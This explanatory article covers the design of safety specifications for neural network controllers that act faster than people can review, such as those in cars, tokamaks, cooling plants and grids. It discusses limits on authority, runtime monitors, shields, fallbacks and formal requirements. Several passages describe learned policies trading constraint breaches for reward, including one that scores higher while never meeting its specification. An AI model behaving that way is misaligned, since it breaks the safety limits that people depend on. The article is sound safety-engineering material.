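# Specifying the behaviour of AI controllers that act faster than people can oversee

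## Why people cannot review these decisions in time

A controller is a device or program that keeps a physical system close to a desired state by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. Thermostats, cruise control and the speed governors of power stations are examples. Engineers traditionally wrote the rule inside a controller by hand, but increasingly they train a neural network instead. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists vehicles, robot arms and power systems among the uses. Many such systems need a new action every few thousandths of a second, or faster. No person can approve actions at that rate, so people have to decide beforehand what the controller may do and build the checks into the machine.

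### The control loop and its time budget

When a car using cruise control follows another on a motorway, radar measures the gap and the closing speed, a program chooses how hard to brake or accelerate, the car does so, and a moment later the radar measures again. This repeated cycle is the control loop. The physical system being controlled is the plant, which here is the car but could also be a generator or a chemical reactor. The rule that turns measurements into actions is the policy. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) write the policy as a = π(o), where the action a is a function π of the observation o.

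Suppose (the numbers are invented) that both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres apart, when the one in front brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. It stops in 30² / (2 × 8) = 56 metres. A follower that can brake equally hard also needs 56 metres, so it must start braking before it has covered the 45-metre gap, which takes 1.5 seconds. Those 1.5 seconds are the time budget, the time between the first sign of danger and the last moment at which an action can still prevent harm. On a wet road, if the follower can brake at only 6 m/s² while the car ahead still brakes at 8, the follower needs 75 metres to stop and the budget shrinks to about 0.9 seconds.

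Latency, the delay between a measurement and the effect of the resulting action, also uses up part of the available time. If the radar takes 0.1 seconds to produce a reading and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, 1.2 of the original 1.5 seconds remain for everything else.

### What a learned policy adds and what it removes

The usual hand-written policy is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It multiplies the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change each by a fixed number, then adds the results. An engineer can read the three numbers and predict how the output will respond.

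A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. Nobody can measure the plasma's shape directly, so the conventional method estimates it from magnetic readings and then runs separate feedback loops for current, shape and position. Tracey and colleagues instead trained a single neural network to turn 92 sensor readings into voltages for 19 coils. They used reinforcement learning, in which the designer writes a reward, a score that specifies what the network should achieve but not how. A training algorithm then adjusts the network until it scores well in simulation.

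Neural network controllers have improved on conventional ones, but by varying amounts. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a single network that replaced both the shape estimate and the PID loops on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The network reached its targets from the first discharge without further tuning. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a kilowatt-scale test rig, the learned controller responded to sudden changes faster than traditional methods did. The gain looks smaller where the loop is simple and well understood. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a network controlled the plasma's height with a typical error of 1 to 5 millimetres,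 about the same as the existing PID controller, but with less effort from the coils. PID and its close relatives are still the working baseline on most of the tokamaks that Xing, Ma and colleagues surveyed.

A neural network controller lacks logic that a person can read. The DIII-D network is small, with 132 inputs, 256 hidden units and 18 outputs, but it still has about 38,000 weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The deployed controller also contains no statement of its purpose, since the reward, as Tracey and colleagues point out, plays no part once training ends.

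In one of the DIII-D tests, the heating was stronger than in the reference case for training. The network kept the plasma's centre on target, but the outer edge moved much closer to the chamber wall. Afterwards, the team could attribute this to higher plasma pressure and to the network driving 15% less total current through the shaping coils. Reading the network's weights beforehand would probably not have revealed the problem. More testing helps, but Li and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give the guarantees that safety-critical uses require.

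### Machine speed and human speed

Power converters, the electronics that connect solar farms and batteries to the grid, switch thousands of times a second (IEEE Electrification, 2022). Engineers often put a slower control loop around a fast one. In *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware* (2025), a controller built from recorded data ran on a ten-dollar microcontroller and sent targets for electrical current to an inner loop that ran eighty times as fast.

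Protection relays detect a short circuit on a power line and order a circuit breaker to open. On the highest-voltage lines, they typically have to act in less than one cycle of the mains, or 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz, according to *Distance Relay Accelerator* (2023). Kasztenny's *Line Protective Relays Suitable for Systems With a High Penetration of Unconventional Sources* describes much faster relays that are conventional devices with no learned part. Machine learning has so far had only peripheral uses in this field. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (2023), from a working group of protection engineers, lists among existing applications a neural network that detects whether the arc remaining after one phase of a line trips has gone out.

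Grid frequency response is slower. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) buys a service called Dynamic Containment. Batteries and other units in the service follow a fixed curve, changing their output in proportion to the frequency error.

The best evidence on how quickly people can take over from an automated system comes from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, most of them in simulators, of how long drivers need to resume control after an alert or a critical event.

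| Loop or response | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma height on DIII-D, conventional loop | 0.05 ms per cycle | Subbotin and colleagues |
| Plasma control, learned policies | 0.1 to 0.25 ms per cycle | Tracey and colleagues; Subbotin and colleagues |
| Power converter, switching | 0.1 to 1 ms per cycle | IEEE Electrification |
| Power converter, slower outer loop | 10 ms per cycle | *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware* |
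| Protection relay, order to trip | 1 to 5 ms | Kasztenny |
| Line fault, from start to cleared (one field case) | 24 ms | Kasztenny |
| Grid frequency response, full output | 1 s | NESO |
| Alert driver brakes for a red stop sign | 0.87 s on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Driver takes over from automation | 2.72 s on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Driver takes over while holding a device | 3.61 s on average | Zhang and colleagues |

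During an average takeover, the DIII-D network issues nearly 11,000 commands. Plasma instabilities grow within milliseconds, so the outcome is decided long before a person could react.

The motorway case is closer, but the averages make people look faster than they would be at reviewing a decision. The figure of 0.87 seconds comes from an experiment in which drivers had to watch for one salient signal and respond in one way. Reviewing a decision takes longer because the reviewer has to understand the situation first. The mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because some drivers had more time than others. The average was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent scenarios and 3.95 in relaxed ones, so the 2.72-second figure is not fixed. Even the urgent average exceeds the 1.5 seconds available in the car example. Individual drivers also varied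 more where the mean was longer, and a designer has to plan for the slow ones. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite judged anything below 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver.

Flight control and automatic emergency braking are also fast loops, since they are useful because they act before a pilot or driver could. Control room operators are less able to intervene quickly than a driver with a foot near the pedal, because they have to pick out the alarm that matters, work out its cause and agree on an action, sometimes by telephone. Building cooling is easier to review. Air and walls store heat, so temperatures change slowly and a person can usually check a proposed setting before it has much effect.

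Computers face the same time limits. An ordinary processor needs milliseconds to run a standard neural network, according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey of learned control in particle physics. Running one in microseconds or less takes special chips programmed with the network's exact arithmetic. Yang and colleagues instead trained a small network to imitate a large one that was too slow for their converter. Any automatic check on a controller's actions must also finish within the control cycle if it runs inside the loop.

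### A worked example: a grid loses a power station

In an alternating-current grid, large generators turn in step with the frequency, which is 50 Hz in Europe. When a power station drops out, demand exceeds supply. The remaining machines at first cover the shortfall with energy stored in their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. This stored energy is the grid's inertia. Engineers often express it through the inertia constant, the number of seconds a machine could deliver its full rated power from its own rotation.

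Take an invented grid with 30 GVA of running machines (a GVA is, roughly, a gigawatt of generating capacity) and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. It stores 30 × 4 = 120 GVA·s, or 120 gigajoules. Now it loses 1.5 GW. The frequency starts to fall at

power lost × 50 / (2 × inertia constant × machine capacity) = 1.5 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.31 Hz per second.

The factor of 2 appears because stored energy varies with the square of speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy. A fall from 50 to 49 Hz is a 2% drop, which releases about 4% of the 120 gigajoules stored, or 4.8 gigajoules. With no response, a 1.5 GW shortfall uses that much energy and brings the grid to 49 Hz in 3.2 seconds. With half the inertia, it takes 1.6 seconds.

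This is a simplification. Some motors draw less power as the frequency falls, which slows the decline. But Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, warns that local voltage disturbances can trip the protection of small generators, which makes the original loss larger.

Britain's grid frequency must legally stay within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz. The example grid would leave that range after 1.6 seconds. Dynamic Containment, which acts without the control room, needs a full second to reach full output, so it would have time. At half the inertia, the grid would leave the range after 0.8 seconds, and Dynamic Containment would no longer clearly be fast enough.

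People do choose how long those seconds last, by setting the minimum inertia. In December 2025 the minimum in force in Britain was 120 GVA·s, the figure used in the example, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025). NESO had proposed in March of that year to lower it to 102 GVA·s, with an estimated saving of £96 million a year. In the example, that change would cut the time to 49 Hz from 3.2 to 2.7 seconds. After two more rounds of scrutiny, a consultation and Bell's review, Ofgem, the energy regulator, declined to approve the change until NESO had explained its assumptions better. The process took nine months, and setting such limits in advance is about the right place for human judgement in a system like this.

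### What people can still do

People have most of their influence before the event. Bell lists the operator's main tools as holding power in reserve, running the system so that no single failure removes too much supply at once, and keeping more inertia on the system. British rules also name a set of events that the grid must survive, and if one of them would push the frequency past its limits, the operator has to change how the system is running beforehand. The motorway equivalent is a longer following distance, where going from 45 to 60 metres raises the time available from 1.5 to 2 seconds. Anyone who has to keep a human in the loop can do so far more credibly when the limits are set than by having someone review each action.

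While the system runs, people can supervise it on a slower cycle by adjusting its targets rather than its individual actions, much as a driver using adaptive cruise control sets the speed and following distance. This works only if the controller stays safe between human decisions.

People can also stop the system, provided the stop takes effect within the time budget and leaves the system in a safe state. A car that halts in a live motorway lane could be hit by other traffic. Switching off a national grid causes the blackout that people are trying to prevent.

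Review afterwards is slow but valuable. A disturbance in August 2019 that affected more than a million customers led to Britain's yearly report on frequency risk. Bell found that the legal requirements on frequency were too unclear for an investigation to establish what the operator was supposed to have done. Without a precise statement of correct behaviour written in advance, reviewers may be unable to tell whether anything went wrong, even if they can reconstruct every millisecond of an event.

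The automatic safeguards also need that statement, the behavioural specification. For the car, it might require a gap that always leaves room to stop, assuming that the radar works and the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s². A runtime monitor checks during the drive whether the requirement and its assumptions still hold. A shield checks each command and replaces unsafe ones, such as an acceleration that would use up the stopping distance. If the radar fails, correcting single commands is no longer enough, so a fallback controller that is simpler and better understood than the network takes over and slows the car. Engineers also prove mathematically that the network, or the shield around it, keeps the gap from every starting state in a given range, including states that testing would miss. The proof holds only as long as its assumptions do, so the car still needs the monitor. The monitor, the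 shield and the fallback all have to work within the time budget, while engineers can spend weeks on the proof.

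## Choosing what the learned model is allowed to control

The simplest way to make a learned controller safer is to give it less to control. There are four main levels of authority. At the lowest, the model advises a person. At the second, it proposes set points, which are target values that a conventional controller then tracks. At the third, it acts on the plant directly within fixed limits. At the highest, it has full authority and is limited only by the physical capacity of the equipment.

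### What the worst action could do

The car from the previous section is following 45 metres behind another at 30 metres per second. Both cars can brake at 8 m/s². The limits in the table are invented.

| Authority | What the model may output | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A message to the driver | A false warning, or none, and the driver has 1.5 seconds to notice |
| Set points | A following distance of 45 to 90 metres | The shortest gap, which still leaves 1.5 seconds |
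| Direct action within limits | Acceleration or braking of up to 2 m/s² | Steady acceleration, which uses up all the spare distance in 3.7 seconds |
| Full authority | Braking of up to 8 m/s², acceleration of up to 4 m/s² | Steady acceleration, which uses up all the spare distance in 2.1 seconds |

The last two rows come from one formula. If the follower accelerates at a for t seconds and the car ahead then brakes hard, the follower has this much distance to spare:

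45 − at²/2 − [(30 + at)² − 30²] / 16 metres.

The second term is the part of the gap already lost, and the third is the extra stopping distance at the higher speed. Limiting each command therefore does not limit the combined effect of successive commands. An acceleration of two metres per second squared is gentle, but if a model wrongly commands it for four seconds, it makes possible a crash that nobody can then prevent.

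Limits on the learned model can also block the right action. If the model can brake at no more than 2 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 225 metres to stop, so a separate emergency braking system must be able to brake harder.

A model that only gives advice leaves the existing controls untouched and is easy to withdraw, but a driver cannot act on advice in 1.5 seconds. Letting the model choose set points suits plants where the conventional loop already works and better targets would improve the results. The designer then has to check only a few slowly changing numbers, but the model cannot improve the loop's fast response. Letting the model act directly makes sense where no conventional loop works well enough, and giving it full authority makes sense where any tighter limit would rule out the actions that keep the plant stable.

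### Data-centre cooling: from advice to set points

In 2016 Google began using a neural network to recommend cooling settings for its data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and applied them by hand. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators learned from the recommendations, for instance to spread the load over more machines, but applying them took too much effort and supervision. By 2018 Google had therefore let the software apply its own choices.

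Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discarded any action it was unsure about and checked the others in the cloud against constraints that the operators had set. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen actions against its own constraints before applying them. Operators could return to conventional rules at any time. Google kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the improvement over historical performance rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later.

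A later trial had a better comparison. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar system, also on a five-minute cycle, at a university and in a mixed-use commercial building. The system alternated daily with the conventional controller for three months, and the team compared only hours with similar weather and load. It used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the other building. The savings grew during the trial, but the team could not tell whether more data, software fixes or cooler weather was the cause. The same uncertainty applies to Google's rise from 12% to 30%.

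The agent in that trial had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, which the software could guarantee, and 24 on later measurements, where it could only predict whether they would be met. At each step it sampled about 100,000 permitted actions, removed those likely to break a constraint later, and chose among the rest. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it returned control to the conventional rules when no safe action remained. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other and ruled out every action, so the engineers had to ask the building managers which constraints were necessary.

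This authority is fairly safe because the water warms slowly. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that servers put 1 megawatt of heat into a loop holding 50 tonnes of water. Warming that water by 1°C takes 210 megajoules. If a bad set point stopped the cooling, the servers would add 300 megajoules in the five minutes before the next decision, and the water would warm by 1.4°C. That leaves time for an alarm to sound and for a conventional controller, and often a person, to step in.

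How much a typical site would save is less clear. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% in one production data centre, but it also cites criticism that Google's early claim of a 40% cut lacked peer review and could not be reproduced. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be poor predictors of savings in operators' own buildings. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes learned control at production scale as still at an early stage.

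### A chemical plant: direct action within limits

At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. The liquid level has to stay steady while the column uses as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not achieved both, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. ENEOS therefore chose this column for reinforcement learning and kept PID control on the loops where it already worked well.

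Engineers from ENEOS and Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, trained the model on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the model moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which stop equipment in dangerous conditions, stayed active and did not depend on the model.

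The first direct run lasted 35 days in early 2022, with no manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over the following year the controller handled temperature swings of about 40°C between seasons and used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years. These are the companies' own accounts, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The 40% figure compares the model with people operating valves, not with the best possible conventional controller.

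In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned a colleague several times during the first run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had time to call because the column changes slowly. A driver or a grid operator with the same doubt would have had to act on it immediately or not at all.

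During the six months of review at ENEOS, the operators applied the model's actions to the real column, so they also saw how it responded. A more common method does not show this. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for the liquid cooling of data centres, proposes first running a model in "shadow mode", where engineers log its decisions and compare them with the existing controller's without applying them. This would expose absurd decisions at no risk, but it cannot show how the plant would respond to the model's actions, because the old controller is still running the plant. Luo and colleagues met a related problem because their historical data came from a controller that rarely varied its settings. Models trained on that data often ignored the settings when making predictions.

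### Tokamaks: close to full authority

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, gave a neural network control of all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time. The network then set new coil voltages 10,000 times a second. In a test of basic manoeuvres, the typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 cm, below the goal of 2 cm. The same method also held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for a fifth of a second, a task that would have taken a great deal of work with conventional methods.

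The team taught the network its operating limits by ending the training simulation and reducing the network's reward whenever the plasma or coils went past a limit, such as the maximum coil current. A network trained this way will usually stay within the limits, but the training does not block a command that would exceed them.

Subbotin and colleagues ran their network on DIII-D every quarter of a millisecond. The software limited each command, but the permitted range was zero to full supply voltage. The experimenters reduced the risk in other ways, letting the network take over partway through a discharge, at the end of other teams' experiments. At first they also kept a faster conventional loop running to hold the plasma's height. When they switched that loop off mid-discharge, the quality of control did not change. Later versions of the network kept the plasma's boundary within 1.5 cm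 of its target.

The worst action could end a discharge before anyone noticed. This authority is acceptable because a lost discharge would only waste an experiment and might damage the chamber wall, and nobody is inside the machine. A failure would be more serious in a fusion power plant, for which Subbotin and colleagues suggest defining a narrow range of normal operation and treating everything outside it as a fault that triggers the machine's protection.

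A less reliable controller can still be useful if it has less authority. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to take a simulated plasma in EAST, a Chinese tokamak, from a small starting shape to its full one. A conventional controller handled vertical stability. In 1,024 simulated runs, the network formed the intended type of plasma in 86% and held it to the end in 58%. At the highest target currents, it held the plasma to the end in only 28%. That is too unreliable for a real machine, but the controller is meant to help people plan experiments on a computer, where a failure wastes only one simulation.

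### Power grids: mostly advice

Learned models with direct control of a working grid are hard to find. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the Texas grid operator, lists two current uses, neither of which controls anything. One tool forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers, and the other flags unusual market prices. PNNL, a US government laboratory, lists a project, HADREC, that applies reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control. The learned power converter described in the previous section ran on a test rig.

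The grid example suggests one reason to limit a controller's authority. A controller that could disconnect 1.5 GW of batteries by mistake would do as much harm as the loss of the power station, and the frequency would leave its legal range in 1.6 seconds. If it controlled only 150 MW, the frequency would fall a tenth as fast and take 16 seconds to leave that range. Dynamic Containment, which needs one second, would easily stop the fall in time. Cutting the controller's authority to a tenth therefore makes the time budget ten times longer, as long as other controllers do not make the same mistake at the same moment.

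### Whether a person should approve each action

The most prominent official advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, favours human approval. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as dams, water works and factories. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and agencies from five other countries published this voluntary advice in December 2025.

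The agencies tell operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because these models can produce plausible but false answers. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance what level of performance will trigger the switch. Before choosing AI, they should also ask whether an established technology would meet the need, much as ENEOS did when it chose its column.

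The opposing view is that a person cannot effectively check a controller in a fast loop, because they cannot assess its actions in time. They either approve everything or slow the controller until it is useless. Worse, their presence can make an unsupervised system look supervised, as with the safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash of 2018.

The time budget settles much of this dispute. At ENEOS, operators were already making a decision about every 15 minutes, or roughly 96 a day, so they could review the model's proposals for half a year. A five-minute cooling cycle produces 288 decisions a day. A person could check each one before it did much harm, but Google's operators found even the advisory version too laborious. In the car, the budget is 1.5 seconds, which is less time than a driver needs on average to take over urgently, and a tokamak's controller acts too fast for anyone to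 review its decisions first.

So the agencies' advice is sound for slow plants, at least while a model is new. For fast ones, a literal reading of it leaves two options: keep the learned model out of the loop, or give it so little authority that its worst action is tolerable. Adding a human approver would not help, because a person only adds to the delay, although the agencies cite latency as one reason for having a human in the loop. Elsewhere in the document, they warn that problems with active AI can escalate before operators become aware of them. There they suggest a more practical remedy, using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors as points at which a person can intervene.

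Human approval fails as a safeguard in fast loops because the checks are nominal, but that alone doesn't justify giving the model authority. Where conventional automation already does the job, the agencies' preference for it has little downside.

### Slow planners above fast controllers

Large general models, such as language models that can read manuals and discuss a fault, typically take seconds to answer, so they cannot run a control loop that repeats every few milliseconds. They can, however, plan and set targets for a small, fast controller, which tracks those targets and reacts to disturbances between updates.

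In the car, a general model might read the traffic reports and choose a new following distance every ten seconds, while the fast controller adjusts the brakes many times a second. The link between them needs several protections. The fast controller should reject any target outside 45 to 90 metres. It should also limit how quickly the target can change, so that the car doesn't surge if the model switches back and forth between the two extremes. Each target also needs an expiry time, so that the car returns to a default distance if the model stops responding.

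A valid target can become dangerous before the next one arrives. On the wet road of the previous section, for example, a 45-metre gap leaves only 0.9 seconds. To restore the 1.5 seconds, the fast controller has to raise the minimum gap to 64 metres without waiting for the planner. It must therefore be safe for every target it accepts and for every way the planner can fail.

CISA and its partners describe a similar division in industry, with predictive models near the machinery and language models mainly in business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. In a commercial example from October 2026, the upper layer has even less authority than the planner in the car. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, reports that Aligned, a data-centre company, is installing Phaidra's AI agents across its sites. The agents read operating documents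 and data from the cooling and power systems, look for early signs of faults and answer operators' questions in ordinary language. They have read-only access, so they cannot change a set point. If an agent misdiagnoses a fault, operators may waste time or make a bad adjustment, but the cooling controllers keep their existing targets until a person changes them.

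## Writing the specification

The limits in the previous section, such as a following distance of 45 to 90 metres, are only part of the behavioural specification that the monitor, the shield and the proofs rely on.

### From hazards to measurable constraints

The work starts with a list of hazards, or situations that could lead to harm. For the following car, the obvious hazard is a gap too short to stop in. To find less obvious ones, engineers can take each command and ask what happens if the controller omits it, gives it needlessly, gives it at the wrong time, or holds it too long or too briefly. These questions come from STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Asking them about the brakes shows that the car might brake for a shadow and be hit from behind, or release the brakes while the traffic ahead is still slowing.

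Each hazard then becomes a constraint on something the car can measure. "Do not tailgate" is too vague to test, so it becomes "the gap is at least 25 metres", which anyone can check against a recording. If the radar can be wrong by half a metre, the measured gap has to be at least 25.5 metres. Some important quantities can't be measured directly. A car can detect how much grip the road offers only when its wheels start to slip, so engineers have to estimate grip from rain, temperature and recent slip, and set the limit cautiously.

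The table shows part of a specification for the car, with invented numbers.

| Hazard | Constraint | Assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits the vehicle ahead | Gap of at least 25 metres | The radar gives a reading every 0.1 seconds | After 0.3 seconds without a reading, the fallback controller takes over |
| A vehicle behind hits the car | No braking above 3 m/s² unless the gap would otherwise fall below 25 metres | The radar does not report objects that are not there | The camera must confirm an object before the car brakes harder |
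| The car enters a closed lane | No wheel crosses a line of cones | The cameras or the map show the closure | The car treats a doubtful lane as closed and slows down |

The last column matters because a statement of the form "if the assumptions hold, the car keeps its gap" is true whenever an assumption is false, whatever the car does. A controller could therefore meet such a specification and still drive into a lorry when its radar failed. The responses also need checking against each other. For example, waiting for the camera to confirm an object leaves less time to avoid it if it is real.

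### The operating domain

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the controller is meant to work. The car industry usually calls it the operational design domain. For the example car, it might be motorways at up to 30 metres per second, with no ice and at least 150 metres of visibility. A narrow domain shortens the list of hazards, though less than one might hope. A car that stays on motorways needs no rule for zebra crossings, but it still needs a rule for people on foot, because someone may be walking away from a breakdown.

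A boundary helps only if the car can detect it in time. For a car that cannot sense ice, "no driving below 3°C" is a workable substitute for "no ice", though it also rules out many safe winter days.

Narrowing the domain can also serve as an emergency fix, as it did for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in spring 2026. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road. Waymo had no lasting remedy yet. NHTSA's reply notes that the company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, and that every affected car had the change by 20 April. The fix was quick, but it protects a car only where the forecast or the map gives warning of the water.

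Inside the domain, the controller still relies on assumptions, for instance that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and that nobody reverses along the motorway. The car can check some assumptions as it drives, such as that its radar is working. It can check others, such as the braking limit of the car ahead, only when it is too late to respond, so the designer has to choose a cautious value beforehand.

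### Ranking rules that can conflict

Suppose a crate lies in the car's lane and cones close the next lane. The designer has ranked the rules from highest to lowest priority: do not hit a person, do not hit a vehicle or large object, stay out of closed lanes, do not brake above 3 m/s², keep up with traffic. The car compares its options on the highest rule and moves to the next rule only to break a tie.

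Travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 75 metres to stop. If the crate is 90 metres away, the car can brake hard and stay in its lane, which breaks the rule on gentle braking but no higher-ranked rule. If the crate is 60 metres away, the car would still hit it at 13 metres per second by braking alone. The ranking then permits a swerve into the closed lane if the car would not hit a worker there.

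Designers could instead give each breach a penalty and let the car minimise the total. That handles small trade-offs better, but a long enough delay might then outweigh the penalty for driving among the cones. A strict ranking prevents this, but every action carries some tiny chance of hitting a person, so a car that always minimised that chance first would never move. The usual solution is for the car to treat a rule as met when the estimated risk is below a set level, and then consider the next rule. The choice of level belongs in the specification, where others can dispute it, rather than in the code.

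### Why a training reward is not a specification

A reward also expresses what the designer wants, but it should not be treated as the specification, because it lets the network trade one thing for another. Suppose a reward gives one point for each second saved on a trip and subtracts 1,000 points whenever the gap falls below the minimum. A policy that saves one second on each of 2,000 trips and breaches the minimum once still gains 1,000 points overall, even though the specification prohibits the breach. With a larger penalty, the policy would have to save more time to offset a breach, but the reward still would not prohibit one.

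Putting the formal requirement into the reward does not solve the problem. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, point out that a network learning by trial and error will break the requirement early in training. They therefore use the reward only for the task, such as reaching a destination quickly, and correct the network's commands separately so that it meets the requirement throughout. Early breaches matter most when the network trains on a real machine, whereas in a simulator they hurt nobody and its behaviour after training is the greater worry.

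*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can score a higher reward than another and still comply less with its specification. In the experiment, a simulated mine pump has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. After training, the team changed the conditions so that high water and methane could occur together. An ordinary learned agent then scored −672, better than the −765 of an agent whose shield adapted to the change, but the ordinary agent never met the logical requirements and the shielded one always did. Two other agents, trained to respect the requirements as constraints, met them every time in training but only about 1% of the time under the new conditions.

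### Writing requirements in signal temporal logic

English is a risky language for specifications. "Keep a gap of 25 metres and restore it quickly if lost" leaves open how quickly, and for how long the gap must then last. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over time. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a number, for example gap − 25 ≥ 0. Two operators add time, as Yüksel and colleagues define them:

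- G[a,b] (always): the statement holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now.
- F[a,b] (eventually): the statement holds at least once in that period.

For a trip of T seconds, the two requirements for the following car are

G[0,T] (gap ≥ 25)

G[0,T] (gap < 25 → F[0,2] (gap ≥ 25)).

The arrow means "if, then", so a car that meets the first requirement automatically meets the second. The second still matters when another driver cuts in and the car fails the first through no fault of its own.

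The second formula has a loophole. A car could spend 1.9 seconds too close, open the gap for an instant, and close up again for another 1.9 seconds. Replacing the last part with F[0,2] G[0,5] (gap ≥ 25) closes the loophole, because the car must then restore the gap within 2 seconds and keep it for 5. Mistakes like this are easier to find in a formula than in a sentence.

The robustness value measures how close the car came to failing, which a true-or-false result does not show. For gap ≥ 25, it is gap − 25. "Always" takes the smallest value in its period and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive result means the car met the requirement, and a negative result means it did not.

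Take an invented recording in which another car cuts in just before the 2-second mark.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 32 | 28 | 22 | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| Gap − 25 | 7 | 3 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Largest value in the next 2 s | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | | |

The first requirement has a robustness of −3, the smallest number in the third row, so the car broke it by 3 metres. The second requirement, "if the gap is lost, it returns within 2 seconds", means the same as "the gap is fine now, or it will be within 2 seconds", so its value at each moment is the number in the bottom row. The smallest of these is 2, so the car met the requirement with 2 metres to spare. The last two cells are empty because the recording ends before their 2 seconds are up.

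The recording has one reading per second, so its robustness values would miss a deeper dip between readings. The values also depend on units. If a specification combines a gap in metres with a speed in metres per second, the result is the smaller number, and changing the speed to kilometres per hour could change which number is smaller, so engineers usually scale each quantity first. Runtime monitors can compute the same values live.

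### Where the minimum gap comes from

These formulas use a minimum distance of 25 metres without justifying it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) derives the minimum from stated assumptions about both cars. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017.

The car ahead, travelling at speed u, brakes as hard as it plausibly can, at B. The follower, travelling at v, needs t seconds to respond. In the worst case it is accelerating at a during that time, so it covers vt + at²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + at. It then brakes at b, the weakest braking that its designers allow for, and needs another (v + at)² / 2b metres. Meanwhile the car ahead has covered u² / 2B metres. To avoid a collision, the follower needs a gap of at least

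vt + at²/2 + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B.

This compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough here because both start at the same speed and the car ahead brakes harder, so the follower is always faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. If the follower could brake harder than the car ahead, the two might collide while braking even though their calculated stopping points were far enough apart, so the designer would need a further check.

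Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The following car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during its response, then brakes at 6 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s².

| | Response of 0.1 s | Response of 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while responding | 3.01 m | 47.25 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 76.00 m | 90.75 m |
| Less the lead car's stopping distance | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
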